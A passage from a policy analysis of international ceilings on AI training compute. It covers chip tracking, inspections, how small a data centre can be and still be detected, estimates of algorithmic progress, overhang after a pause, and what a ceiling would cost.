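Supporters of an international ceiling want to track the chips themselves, which is feasible because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could monitor production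 at these companies and that governments could halt it if monitoring failed.

Under their scheme, a register would record each new AI chip's chain of custody, meaning every handover from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Members of the agreement would by default refuse any transfer to a buyer outside it, and would stop production at any plant where inspectors could not track the output. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add checks on buyers' identities and on each chip's location after sale. Because the register tracks each chip separately, it would in principle work whether the compute ceiling was low or high.

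Chips that companies have already bought are harder to account for. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If each matched an H100 and all ran together at 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform 10^27 FLOP in a month. Ownership records therefore cannot rule out a violation of even the highest proposed ceiling, although a site with a million chips would be very hard to overlook.

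One objection to searching for old chips is that new chips will soon outnumber them. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. Their reply is sound, since a hidden cluster can complete the same training run however many registered chips exist elsewhere.

Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility. They do not examine whether governments would accept the legal and commercial costs, or how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

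### Inspections and repeated workloads

Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to see whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They could also use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. The operator would switch off any chips whose activity inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would check that those chips stayed off.

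For declared training runs, inspectors could repeat part of the work, an idea that Koopmanschap and Barten trace to a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. In a typical version, the developer saves a series of checkpoints and keeps the code and data used between them. An inspector picks some stretches at random, runs each again from its starting checkpoint, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. Large clusters do not reproduce their results perfectly, so the comparison has to allow for small differences. If a share f of the stretches is false and the inspector repeats k of them, the chance of finding at least one false stretch is:

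**1 − (1 − f)^k**

Suppose a training run is divided into 1,000 equal stretches and the developer has falsified 5 per cent of them. Repeating 60 stretches chosen at random takes 6 per cent of the run's compute and gives about a 95 per cent chance of discovering the fraud.

A successful repeat confirms the declared work but doesn't show what the chips did the rest of the time. An operator might say that its 10,000 H100s only answer customers' questions. Over 30 days, those chips would perform 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation and 1.04 × 10^25 at 40 per cent. An inspector who could not tell these rates apart would be unsure about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice what MIRI's draft allows for a training run. Under a low ceiling, inspectors at large sites therefore have to identify the type of work as well as count the operations.

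Chips that recorded their own use would make training compute easier to verify. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them weak against a determined opponent. He cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. A treaty signed in the next few years would have to rely mainly on inspectors.

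### From a ceiling to a building

Inspectors can only visit sites they know about. To see how large an illegal site would have to be, divide the ceiling by the work that one chip can do in the time available:

**chips needed = ceiling ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × seconds of training)**

At 10^15 FLOP/s and 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.04 × 10^21 FLOP in 30 days. The power figures use Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100s.

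| Ceiling (FLOP) | H100s for a 30-day run | Power | H100s for a one-year run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | about 1,000 | 1 MW | about 80 | 0.08 MW |
| 10^25 | about 10,000 | 10 MW | about 800 | 0.8 MW |
| 10^26 | about 100,000 | 100 MW | about 8,000 | 8 MW |
| 10^27 | about 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW | about 80,000 | 80 MW |

Training runs for leading models usually last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, so most would fall between the two columns. More efficient chips would lower the power figures and let the same computing capacity fit into a smaller building.

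Koopmanschap and Barten found that data centres are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, and much harder to find below that size. At 10 MW, a data centre needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size and visible in satellite images. At 1 MW, the equipment resembles that of a hospital or a hotel. There are also many more candidates at smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

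The 10 MW line is uncertain because it rests on one open analysis, which included only four test facilities below 10 MW. A computer program that classified satellite images missed all four and found every test facility above the line. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

If this detection threshold is roughly right, a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is the easiest to enforce, because even a year-long run would need about eight times the detectable number of chips. A ceiling of 10^26 is enforceable against runs of normal length, but a developer could stay just below the threshold by spreading the run over a year. At 10^25, a 30-day run is right at the threshold. A month-long run that exceeds MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 needs only about 1 MW, which is well below the threshold. R1 reached Grok 3's level with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a ceiling low enough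 to have prevented that would be hard to enforce by searching for buildings.

These findings also assume that nobody is trying to hide a facility. Deliberate concealment makes facilities of every size harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be hard to hide. A facility at the top of that range could perform 10^26 FLOP in a month.

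In MIRI's proposal, Scher and colleagues would combine the search for buildings with supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work and whistleblower protection, to avoid relying on any one method. If a register covered all new chips, governments would need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten still regard this search as the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the limit falls.

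### The sixteen-chip allowance

MIRI calculates that a group of 16 H100s, the largest its draft leaves unmonitored, would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. For that to be true, each chip must sustain about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 730 × 86,400) ≈ 9.9 × 10^14

This is the H100's peak speed in 16-bit format, which no real training run achieves. It is also 50 per cent of the peak speed in 8-bit format, the rate Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, so the figure is correct for efficient 8-bit training. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit format, the run would take about 1,800 days, or nearly five years.

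The allowance protects the main ceiling well, because few developers would spend two years on a run that would probably be outdated when it finished. It gives less protection to the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models, which 16 chips would reach in 73 days at MIRI's assumed speed.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers can also train one model in several data centres at once. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter article written soon after the veto of California's SB 1047 in 2024, argued that this could defeat rules that apply to each facility separately. If cloud companies must identify only customers who rent enough compute for a large run, a developer can split the run among several companies and stay below the threshold at each.

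The article described the difficulties of training a model across distant sites. Chips have to exchange updates to the model constantly during training, and distance slows the exchange. Its author did not know whether developers could combine data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips, and thought it unlikely that millions of home computers would ever train a leading model together. But almost everyone in the field had a reason to work on the problem. Large companies wanted to draw on several power grids, universities wanted to pool their few chips, and Chinese developers had to work around American export controls. In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still listed training methods that need less communication between chips among the trends that make a ceiling harder to enforce.

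Splitting a run across sites does not change its total, so a law that counts operations across all sites would still forbid it. How hard the split run is to find depends on the ceiling. A 30-day run of 10^26 FLOP divided among ten sites would need about 10,000 H100s at each, which is still enough to detect. A 30-day run of 10^24 FLOP would need only about 100 per site, which would fit in a shipping container. About sixty of the 16-chip groups that MIRI would leave unmonitored could also supply the computing power for the smaller run, if their owners could connect them efficiently.

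A chip register is more reliable than searching for buildings, because it tracks each chip wherever it is. But Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips, and leave open whether people could also exceed a compute limit with consumer graphics cards. Scher and colleagues warn that if training methods keep improving, ordinary computers will eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

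## Where to set the ceiling and how fast it goes out of date

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, so MIRI calls its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP a best guess and expects negotiators to revisit it. Anyone setting a ceiling has to judge how far below the unknown danger point to put it, and how quickly better training methods will lower that point.

### Why MIRI chose 10^24

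MIRI estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. Some models near the frontier have already used more compute than that, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP).

The main reason for setting the ceiling below the best existing models is caution. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, not to freeze AI at its present level for its own sake, as someone worried about lost jobs might. It hopes that the danger begins above the best existing models, but it can't say how far above, so it would keep new models weaker than those. It also notes that AI companies have begun to say they cannot rule out that their models could give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. And it thinks AI could plausibly carry out frontier AI research by itself within a couple of years. If many people had such a system, inspectors would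 find it harder to tell whether anyone was breaking a ban on research.

Another reason is that MIRI, when it chose the number, imagined an agreement taking effect one to two years later, and developers would keep improving their methods until then. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of that wait would match a run of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time MIRI chose the number. If it falls tenfold a year, the run would match one of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and much of the safety margin would be gone before the agreement began.

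MIRI acknowledges that a higher ceiling would be easier to monitor, because inspectors would notice 100,000 chips much sooner than 1,000, but it gives this little weight. To spare ordinary users, it set a separate threshold of 10^22 FLOP at which developers need approval, a level hobbyists are unlikely to reach by accident.

The lower figure also carries a risk, because inspectors would check training methods only in runs above it. MIRI assumes that even someone with secretly developed methods could not train a superintelligence with compute below that figure.

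### What a ceiling of 10^27 assumes

Aguirre and Miotti's group would both allow a thousand times as much compute. To control dangerous systems below the cap, Aguirre relies mainly on liability and regulation, and Miotti's group relies mainly on licensing. People who trust regulators to recognise a dangerous project can therefore accept the higher ceiling more easily.

A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is also easier to enforce than one of 10^24, but it is less tested, because it would allow larger training runs than any publicly known. Many developers have trained models with more than 10^24 FLOP without causing a catastrophe. That record supports the lower ceiling only as long as a model trained at that ceiling is no more capable than models people have already used.

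### How better methods wear a ceiling down

Suppose that a capability takes D operations with today's methods, and that each year's improvements divide the requirement by g. After t years it takes D ÷ g^t operations. A ceiling K keeps the capability out of reach until those two numbers are equal, which takes this many years:

**t = ln(D ÷ K) ÷ ln(g)**

Writers on compute limits have mostly taken g to be about 3. The figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training. In February 2026, Ho gave a best guess of 10 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which counted all training compute.

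A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^24 in about 4.2 years if the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, and in two years if it falls by a factor of 10 each year.

The same formula shows how long the record of harmless models supports each ceiling. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 500 times the 10^24 FLOP that the MIRI draft allows. A developer within that limit could match Grok 4 in early 2031 if progress is threefold a year, and in early 2028 if it is tenfold. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP already allows more compute than Grok 4 used, so the record doesn't cover models trained at that ceiling.

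Even the lower ceiling, the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP, looks less safe given DeepSeek-R1, which roughly matched Grok 3 in January 2025 with less than four times that much training compute. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would take about 15 months for that level of performance to fit under the ceiling, or seven months if it fell tenfold. At either rate, a developer could already train a model as good as Grok 3 within the limit. The MIRI draft would still hold new models well below the frontier of late 2026, but by less than one would expect from the raw compute figures.

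A ceiling also stops only part of the growth in AI capability. If training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, the rate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and methods improve threefold a year, the combined effect is equivalent to a 15-fold annual increase in compute. A ceiling would reduce that to the threefold gain from methods. If methods improve tenfold a year, a ceiling would leave the larger source of growth in place.

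### How fast methods are improving

The threefold estimate was never precise, and Epoch AI reports that with updated data its 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The calculation also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower.

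Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues used their capability scale for AI models to calculate a rate of about sixfold a year. As a check, they looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. The median was about tenfold, but individual comparisons ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and they considered the method unreliable. Epoch AI illustrates the problem with GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. Repeating that gain every month would mean a 244-million-fold improvement in a year.

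The highest estimate comes from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each of 13 capability levels and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

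One commenter objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had inflated the result because they used a lot of compute for their ability. Scher removed both and got 16-fold and 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew that claim. Other objections remained: the rates for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, newer models may be better tuned to the tests, and many of them reason for longer before answering, which replaces some training compute with inference compute. Even so, the two made similar forecasts of how much less compute developers would need a year later to match a DeepSeek model from September 2025. Scher predicted a 20-fold fall and the commenter about 13-fold.

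The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. In a comparison by Scher, the newer model did better on tests with a tenth of the training compute. It used 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so a ceiling of 10^24 would have allowed it. Part of its lead came from reasoning at length, since the two models performed very similarly before post-training.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to separate improvements shared across the field from advantages particular to one developer. Shared improvements cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. The smallest amount of compute any major developer used to reach one fixed, low score fell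 much faster, from about 1.3 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP in roughly two years.

The faster figure matters more for setting a ceiling, because the limit has to hold against the most efficient developer, not the average one. Mertens and colleagues found that, among smaller models, some developers got up to 61 times as much from their compute as others. That gap equals almost four years of progress at the threefold rate, so a limit based on average results could be that far out of date when it takes effect.

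*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, collects several estimates that put algorithmic progress at three- to fourfold a year and treats them as independent confirmation of one another. One is a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Another comes from the falling price of running open models, which reflects the cost of answering questions with a finished model and so is not evidence about the compute needed to train one.

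### Whether progress would continue under a ceiling

All these rates come from years in which developers could train larger models whenever they could afford to. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect slower progress under a compute limit. Earlier work had estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold in total between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that other known improvements contributed less than another factor of ten.

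Most of the rest came from two changes that help large models more than small ones. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Together they made up 88 per cent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. If better methods help mainly when developers also scale up, a ceiling would slow the improvement of methods too.

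This evidence is weaker for a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP than it first appears. The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to 10^23. Epoch AI calculates that their figures imply gains of about 2.2-fold a year at that scale, not counting better post-training. The figures also leave out most of the improvement in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain most of the recent progress. Capabilities rose during the year before February 2026 even though training compute grew little. A developer under a ceiling could still clean its data, generate better examples and build better tasks for reinforcement learning.

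| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a requirement to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^23 FLOP | 2.2-fold | 5.7 years |
| Ho's 2024 paper | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10-fold | 2 years |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

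The higher rates mostly describe catching up, when developers reproduce an ability that some model already has. Scher notes that these developers can train on the stronger model's output and know that the goal is achievable. Developers lack these advantages when they pursue an ability that no model has yet, so progress beyond the frontier may be slower. New models under the MIRI ceiling, if trained on the output of existing ones, might approach the old frontier quickly and then improve more slowly.

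AI itself could speed up progress again. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that developers may automate research on training methods relatively early, because it is mostly ordinary intellectual and engineering work. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated AI progress with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers, and progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations. That figure is not a forecast probability, and the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which a ceiling would make worse. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell writes that even millions of automated researchers might struggle to divide up their work and recombine the results.

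A planner would be unwise to assume progress slower than threefold a year without restrictions on research, and should be prepared for tenfold.

### How many models would cross each line

Better methods reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, and as training budgets grow, more models exceed any fixed ceiling. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed different compute levels, assuming that total AI compute grows about fourfold a year.

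| Threshold (FLOP) | Models by end of 2026 (median) | Models by end of 2028 (median) | 90% interval for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, as in the EU | 77 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26, as in California and New York | 24 | 81 | 45–148 |
| 10^27 | 2 | 27 | 9–56 |

The forecast for the end of 2026 may prove slightly too high for the largest training runs, since no publicly known run had passed 10^27 FLOP by September. However, its interval for that year includes zero runs above that level.

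On these numbers, a law that screens models will create more work for regulators each year. They can respond by raising the threshold, as Erben and colleagues recommended for the EU. A ceiling has to fall over time, because the same amount of training compute produces a more capable model each year. A legislature that used one number for both purposes would have good reasons to both raise and lower it.

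If the forecast's median is right, a higher ceiling of 10^27 would stop about 27 models by the end of 2028.

### Ways to revise the number

The faster methods improve, the more often the expert panel proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues would have to meet. If the panel meets once a year and methods improve tenfold in that time, the limit will be ten times too high just before each meeting. To compensate, the panel would have to set the limit ten times lower than current methods require, or meet more often. If it met every three months, setting the limit 1.8 times lower would be enough.

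The legal procedure for changing a threshold can take longer than the experts' work. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a rule it issues without full approval by Parliament. Ansari points out that the AI Act contains no automatic formula for updating the threshold, so someone has to decide on each change.

Under the MIRI draft's emergency procedure, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the compute limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto, and according to Scher and colleagues, a proposal fails when the members cannot agree. Either government could therefore restore the old, looser limit by refusing to approve the new one.

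A treaty could reverse this default by lowering the ceiling on a schedule unless both governments agreed to hold it. But estimates of how fast methods improve vary too much to determine the rate. If the ceiling fell threefold a year while methods improved tenfold, it would be 37 times too high after three years. With those rates swapped, it would be 37 times lower than necessary, and a ceiling that began at 10^24 would have fallen to 10^21.

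Al Ramiah and colleagues would adjust the limit using broad capability tests, which could replace the guess with a measurement. But mistakes in the data could distort it. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200-fold a year because the compute figures for a couple of models were wrong. Inspectors with access to training records would have much better data than outsiders do now. They would still learn about a more efficient method only after someone had trained a model with it, so the limit would always lag somewhat.

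Another proposal ties the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around that, but the rule would fail as a ceiling. If it rose with the largest run, developers could raise their own limit by training bigger models. If it stayed at the largest run on the day the treaty began, better methods would weaken it as they would any other fixed limit.

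### Restricting research on training methods

Besides revising the ceiling as progress lowers compute needs, the MIRI draft would restrict research to try to stop that progress. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but give three reasons for doing it here. Steady improvement would make ever smaller clusters dangerous. Sudden advances could do the same without warning, as when the transformer cut compute needs about 7.2-fold, equivalent to around two years of average progress. And an approach to AI other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

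The broad definition of methods used to create frontier models covers model designs, training algorithms, and ways of selecting and generating data. It leaves out methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as better prompts, so people could keep finding better ways to use existing models.

Small experiments would be hard to police because no compute limit could catch them. The largest experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used about 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs in about 42 minutes. Enforcement would have to focus on people, through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

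A compute ceiling would slow research because many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale, and nobody could lawfully test them above the ceiling. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI says many ideas fail this way in the company's own work. Researchers would also progress more slowly if they couldn't publish or share results. But the number of specialists matters less if AI can do the research, because anyone with a capable model could then run experiments that now require a specialist. Restrictions on research would work best if governments adopted them before such models were widely available.

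### The squeeze

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes how unchecked progress forces governments to lower the ceiling once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. As the compute needed for such a model keeps falling, small unmonitored clusters become sufficient, and eventually a single consumer graphics card might be enough.

The table shows how soon that could happen, depending on how much compute a dangerous model needs today. Ten thousand H100s perform about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a data centre of that size is about the smallest that outsiders can usually find. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Each cell gives the time at threefold progress, then at tenfold progress.

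| Compute a dangerous model needs today | Until 10,000 H100s suffice in 30 days | Until 16 H100s suffice in a year | Until one H100 suffices in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Already | 3.6 or 1.7 years | 6.1 or 2.9 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.1 or 1 year | 5.6 or 2.7 years | 8.2 or 3.9 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 4.2 or 2 years | 7.7 or 3.7 years | 10.3 or 4.9 years |

Even if training a dangerous model takes as much as 10^27 FLOP today, satellite searches for large buildings would no longer be enough to enforce a safe ceiling within two to about four years. A complete register of chips would add roughly two to three and a half years. After that, governments could either keep an enforceable ceiling that permits dangerous models or lower it to a level that people could exceed unnoticed.

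They could also monitor smaller groups of chips, but not for long. Scher and colleagues calculate that if training methods become three times as efficient each year, the cluster size that inspectors must watch shrinks by two-thirds each year. An allowance of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, two after two, and less than one after three. Money would not be an obstacle either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips deliver about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year. Combined with the threefold annual improvement in methods, that would cut the cost of a million-dollar training run to about $17,000 in three years.

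A halt might take decades, and governments will have that long only if progress in methods slows. If research restrictions cut the yearly improvement to 20 per cent, a dangerous model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would stay out of reach of 16 H100s for about 34 years, rather than 5.6. One secret discovery as important as the transformer would shorten that by 11 years.

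## What a ceiling would cost and what happens when it is lifted

Even if compute is a fair proxy for danger and inspectors can verify how much is used, a ceiling would deny people the benefits of stronger models. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is worse.

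### The benefits a limit would forgo

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would stop the leading companies from training new flagship models, but small, efficient models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B would remain legal with the inspectors' approval.

A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would not forbid any publicly known model. It might stop the run that Anthropic has postponed until January 2027, if Nesov's guess that the run would use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP is right. Most of the burden on developers would come later, but perhaps not much later. A developer that increased the compute used in its training runs fivefold a year would get from Grok 4's total to the ceiling in about five months.

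The MIRI draft softens the lower limit by leaving existing models in use. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Companies could keep selling them and improve the prompts and tools around them. The draft also allows 10^23 FLOP of further training, enough to train a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token on about 450 billion tokens of new text. That should be plenty to teach it about recent events. People would lose the additional capabilities of the stronger models that would have followed, and that loss would grow every year.

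The draft's exemptions for medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety tests would preserve some new work too. They would allow supervised runs above the ceiling and could create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The presumption may be enough for many medical projects, since even the protein model xTrimoPGLM fell within this range.

These exemptions suit narrow systems, but some of the largest hoped-for benefits depend on general ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. An AI able to do medical research that broadly could probably do AI research as well, and the draft aims to stop development before AI can do that.

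Whether a delay is worth such a loss depends partly on its length. Suppose that in each year of delay 10 million people die whom better medicine would have saved (an invented figure). In a world of 8 billion people, a one-year delay saves more lives than are lost if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points, and a 20-year halt does so if it lowers the chance by more than 2.5 points. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent could accept either, while someone who puts it at 1 per cent could accept only the shorter one. Counting future generations would make the case for delay much stronger.

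Investors would lose money too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) links roughly 40 per cent of the stock market to AI. Under a ceiling, most chips would still be used to answer customers' questions, but share prices also reflect the hope of better models.

### Overhang

An overhang is compute or methods that build up while a restriction bars their use in large training runs. Factories keep making chips, which companies install to serve customers, and researchers keep finding better training methods. When governments lift the ceiling, a developer can switch the chips to training and apply several years of improvements at once.

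Suppose a pause begins when the largest runs use 5 × 10^26 FLOP and lasts three years. If the compute available for a single run grows fourfold a year, the first run afterwards could use 64 times as much as the old record. If methods also improve threefold a year, each operation would achieve as much as 27 did before. Together, these gains equal a 1,700-fold increase in compute, or about 29 points on Epoch AI's capability index at the earlier rate of 9 points per tenfold increase. By comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart, and the public had more than two years of intermediate models to learn from between them.

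Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe the same mechanism for a different limit, on how well models predict text, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They expect that a company freed from the limit could return close to the original trend. Unused methods could also leak, or a rival could steal them, before the limit ends.

If developers caught up completely after a pause, the pause would delay a dangerous model only if it lasted past the date when they would otherwise have built one. A three-year pause would delay the model by two years if that date was one year away, and not at all if it was four years away. Developers would probably catch up only partly, because researchers could not test their ideas at scale during the pause and companies might buy fewer chips.

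A government could also break the agreement while it was in force. A site the size of Colossus 2 could perform 10^27 FLOP in under a month, so other countries would have little time to respond, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. If countries dismantled their chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI. Under the draft, countries would instead gather their chips at declared sites, where other countries could watch them and, if necessary, disable them.

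Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a restriction harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They add that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates some overhang, and that governments might keep a limit permanently or lift it gradually.

The reply depends on how much a month is worth at different stages. Suppose that without a pause, AI would take over all programming in 12 months and surpass top experts at nearly everything 18 months after that. With a pause, the first milestone comes after 36 months, but the overhang shortens the second stage to six months. The world gains 24 months before the first milestone and loses 12 after it, so the pause is worthwhile unless a month in the second stage is worth more than two in the first.

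*How to pace the US frontier*, written in August 2026 by the research group AI Futures Project, argues that slowing down matters most late in the process, when going too fast is riskier and more capable AI can help with safety research. Anyone who agrees has a reason to prefer a later pause, or one that leaves less overhang.

Governments could reduce the overhang in advance. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose quotas on chip production that could be adjusted as stockpiles grow. The MIRI draft's restrictions on research would limit the build-up of methods. Governments could also raise the ceiling in steps. At tenfold a year, for instance, going from 10^24 to 10^27 would take three years. But a gradual increase is possible only if the agreement ends in an orderly way. AI Futures Project calls the unused compute "dry tinder" and warns of a very fast takeoff if an international agreement dissolves.

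### Pressure on the other inputs

Training compute is only one input to AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) also lists compute for experiments and the labor of researchers and AI systems. A ceiling on individual training runs would leave developers free to spend more on these other inputs.

One estimate suggests that delaying a training run does little to slow dangerous capabilities if research continues. Anthropic's postponement delays a pre-training run by six weeks while its research continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calculates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. By contrast, Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 per cent of a company's compute from January 2027 would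 delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

Both estimates come from the same group, and neither models a permanent ceiling. A ceiling that banned every large run for years would slow developers far more than a six-week delay would. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer can make up for much of a missing training run with experiments.

A ceiling also encourages developers to invest in more efficient training, and the MIRI draft would restrict research to prevent this. The incentive would be weaker under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, at least at first, because most developers could still improve their models by making them larger.

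Exempting every model finished before the agreement takes effect would also give companies a strong incentive to train the largest model they can before the deadline. Negotiators could remove that incentive by exempting only models that existed on the day the talks became public.

### The American lead over China

In August 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that the United States led China in raw capability by about four to eight months. It estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered.

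A national ceiling could therefore last about a year before American companies lost their lead, and the United States could then loosen it. An international ceiling could last years, perhaps decades, but only if other countries joined. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up in a couple of years.

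Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, considers the American lead in months less important than the roughly nine-to-one American advantage in compute. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The United States could use up some of its lead and still match China's pace with a fraction of its own chips.

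That argument is about limiting research while continuing to deploy AI, so it applies less well to a low training ceiling. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient for frontier models, but an American company limited to 10^24 FLOP can use only about 1,000 H100s for a month-long run. Its other chips could run experiments and serve customers but could not make the model larger. Chinese companies have already trained models above that limit. A national ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would preserve much more of the American advantage and also slow American companies much less.

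Parrack points out that the American lead means little if China can steal a model's weights, and that American companies are not on course to stop a determined state from stealing them. Slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States further ahead, as AI Futures Project also suggests.

### Amodei's objection to a pause

Amodei wants to slow AI development, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build AI safely.

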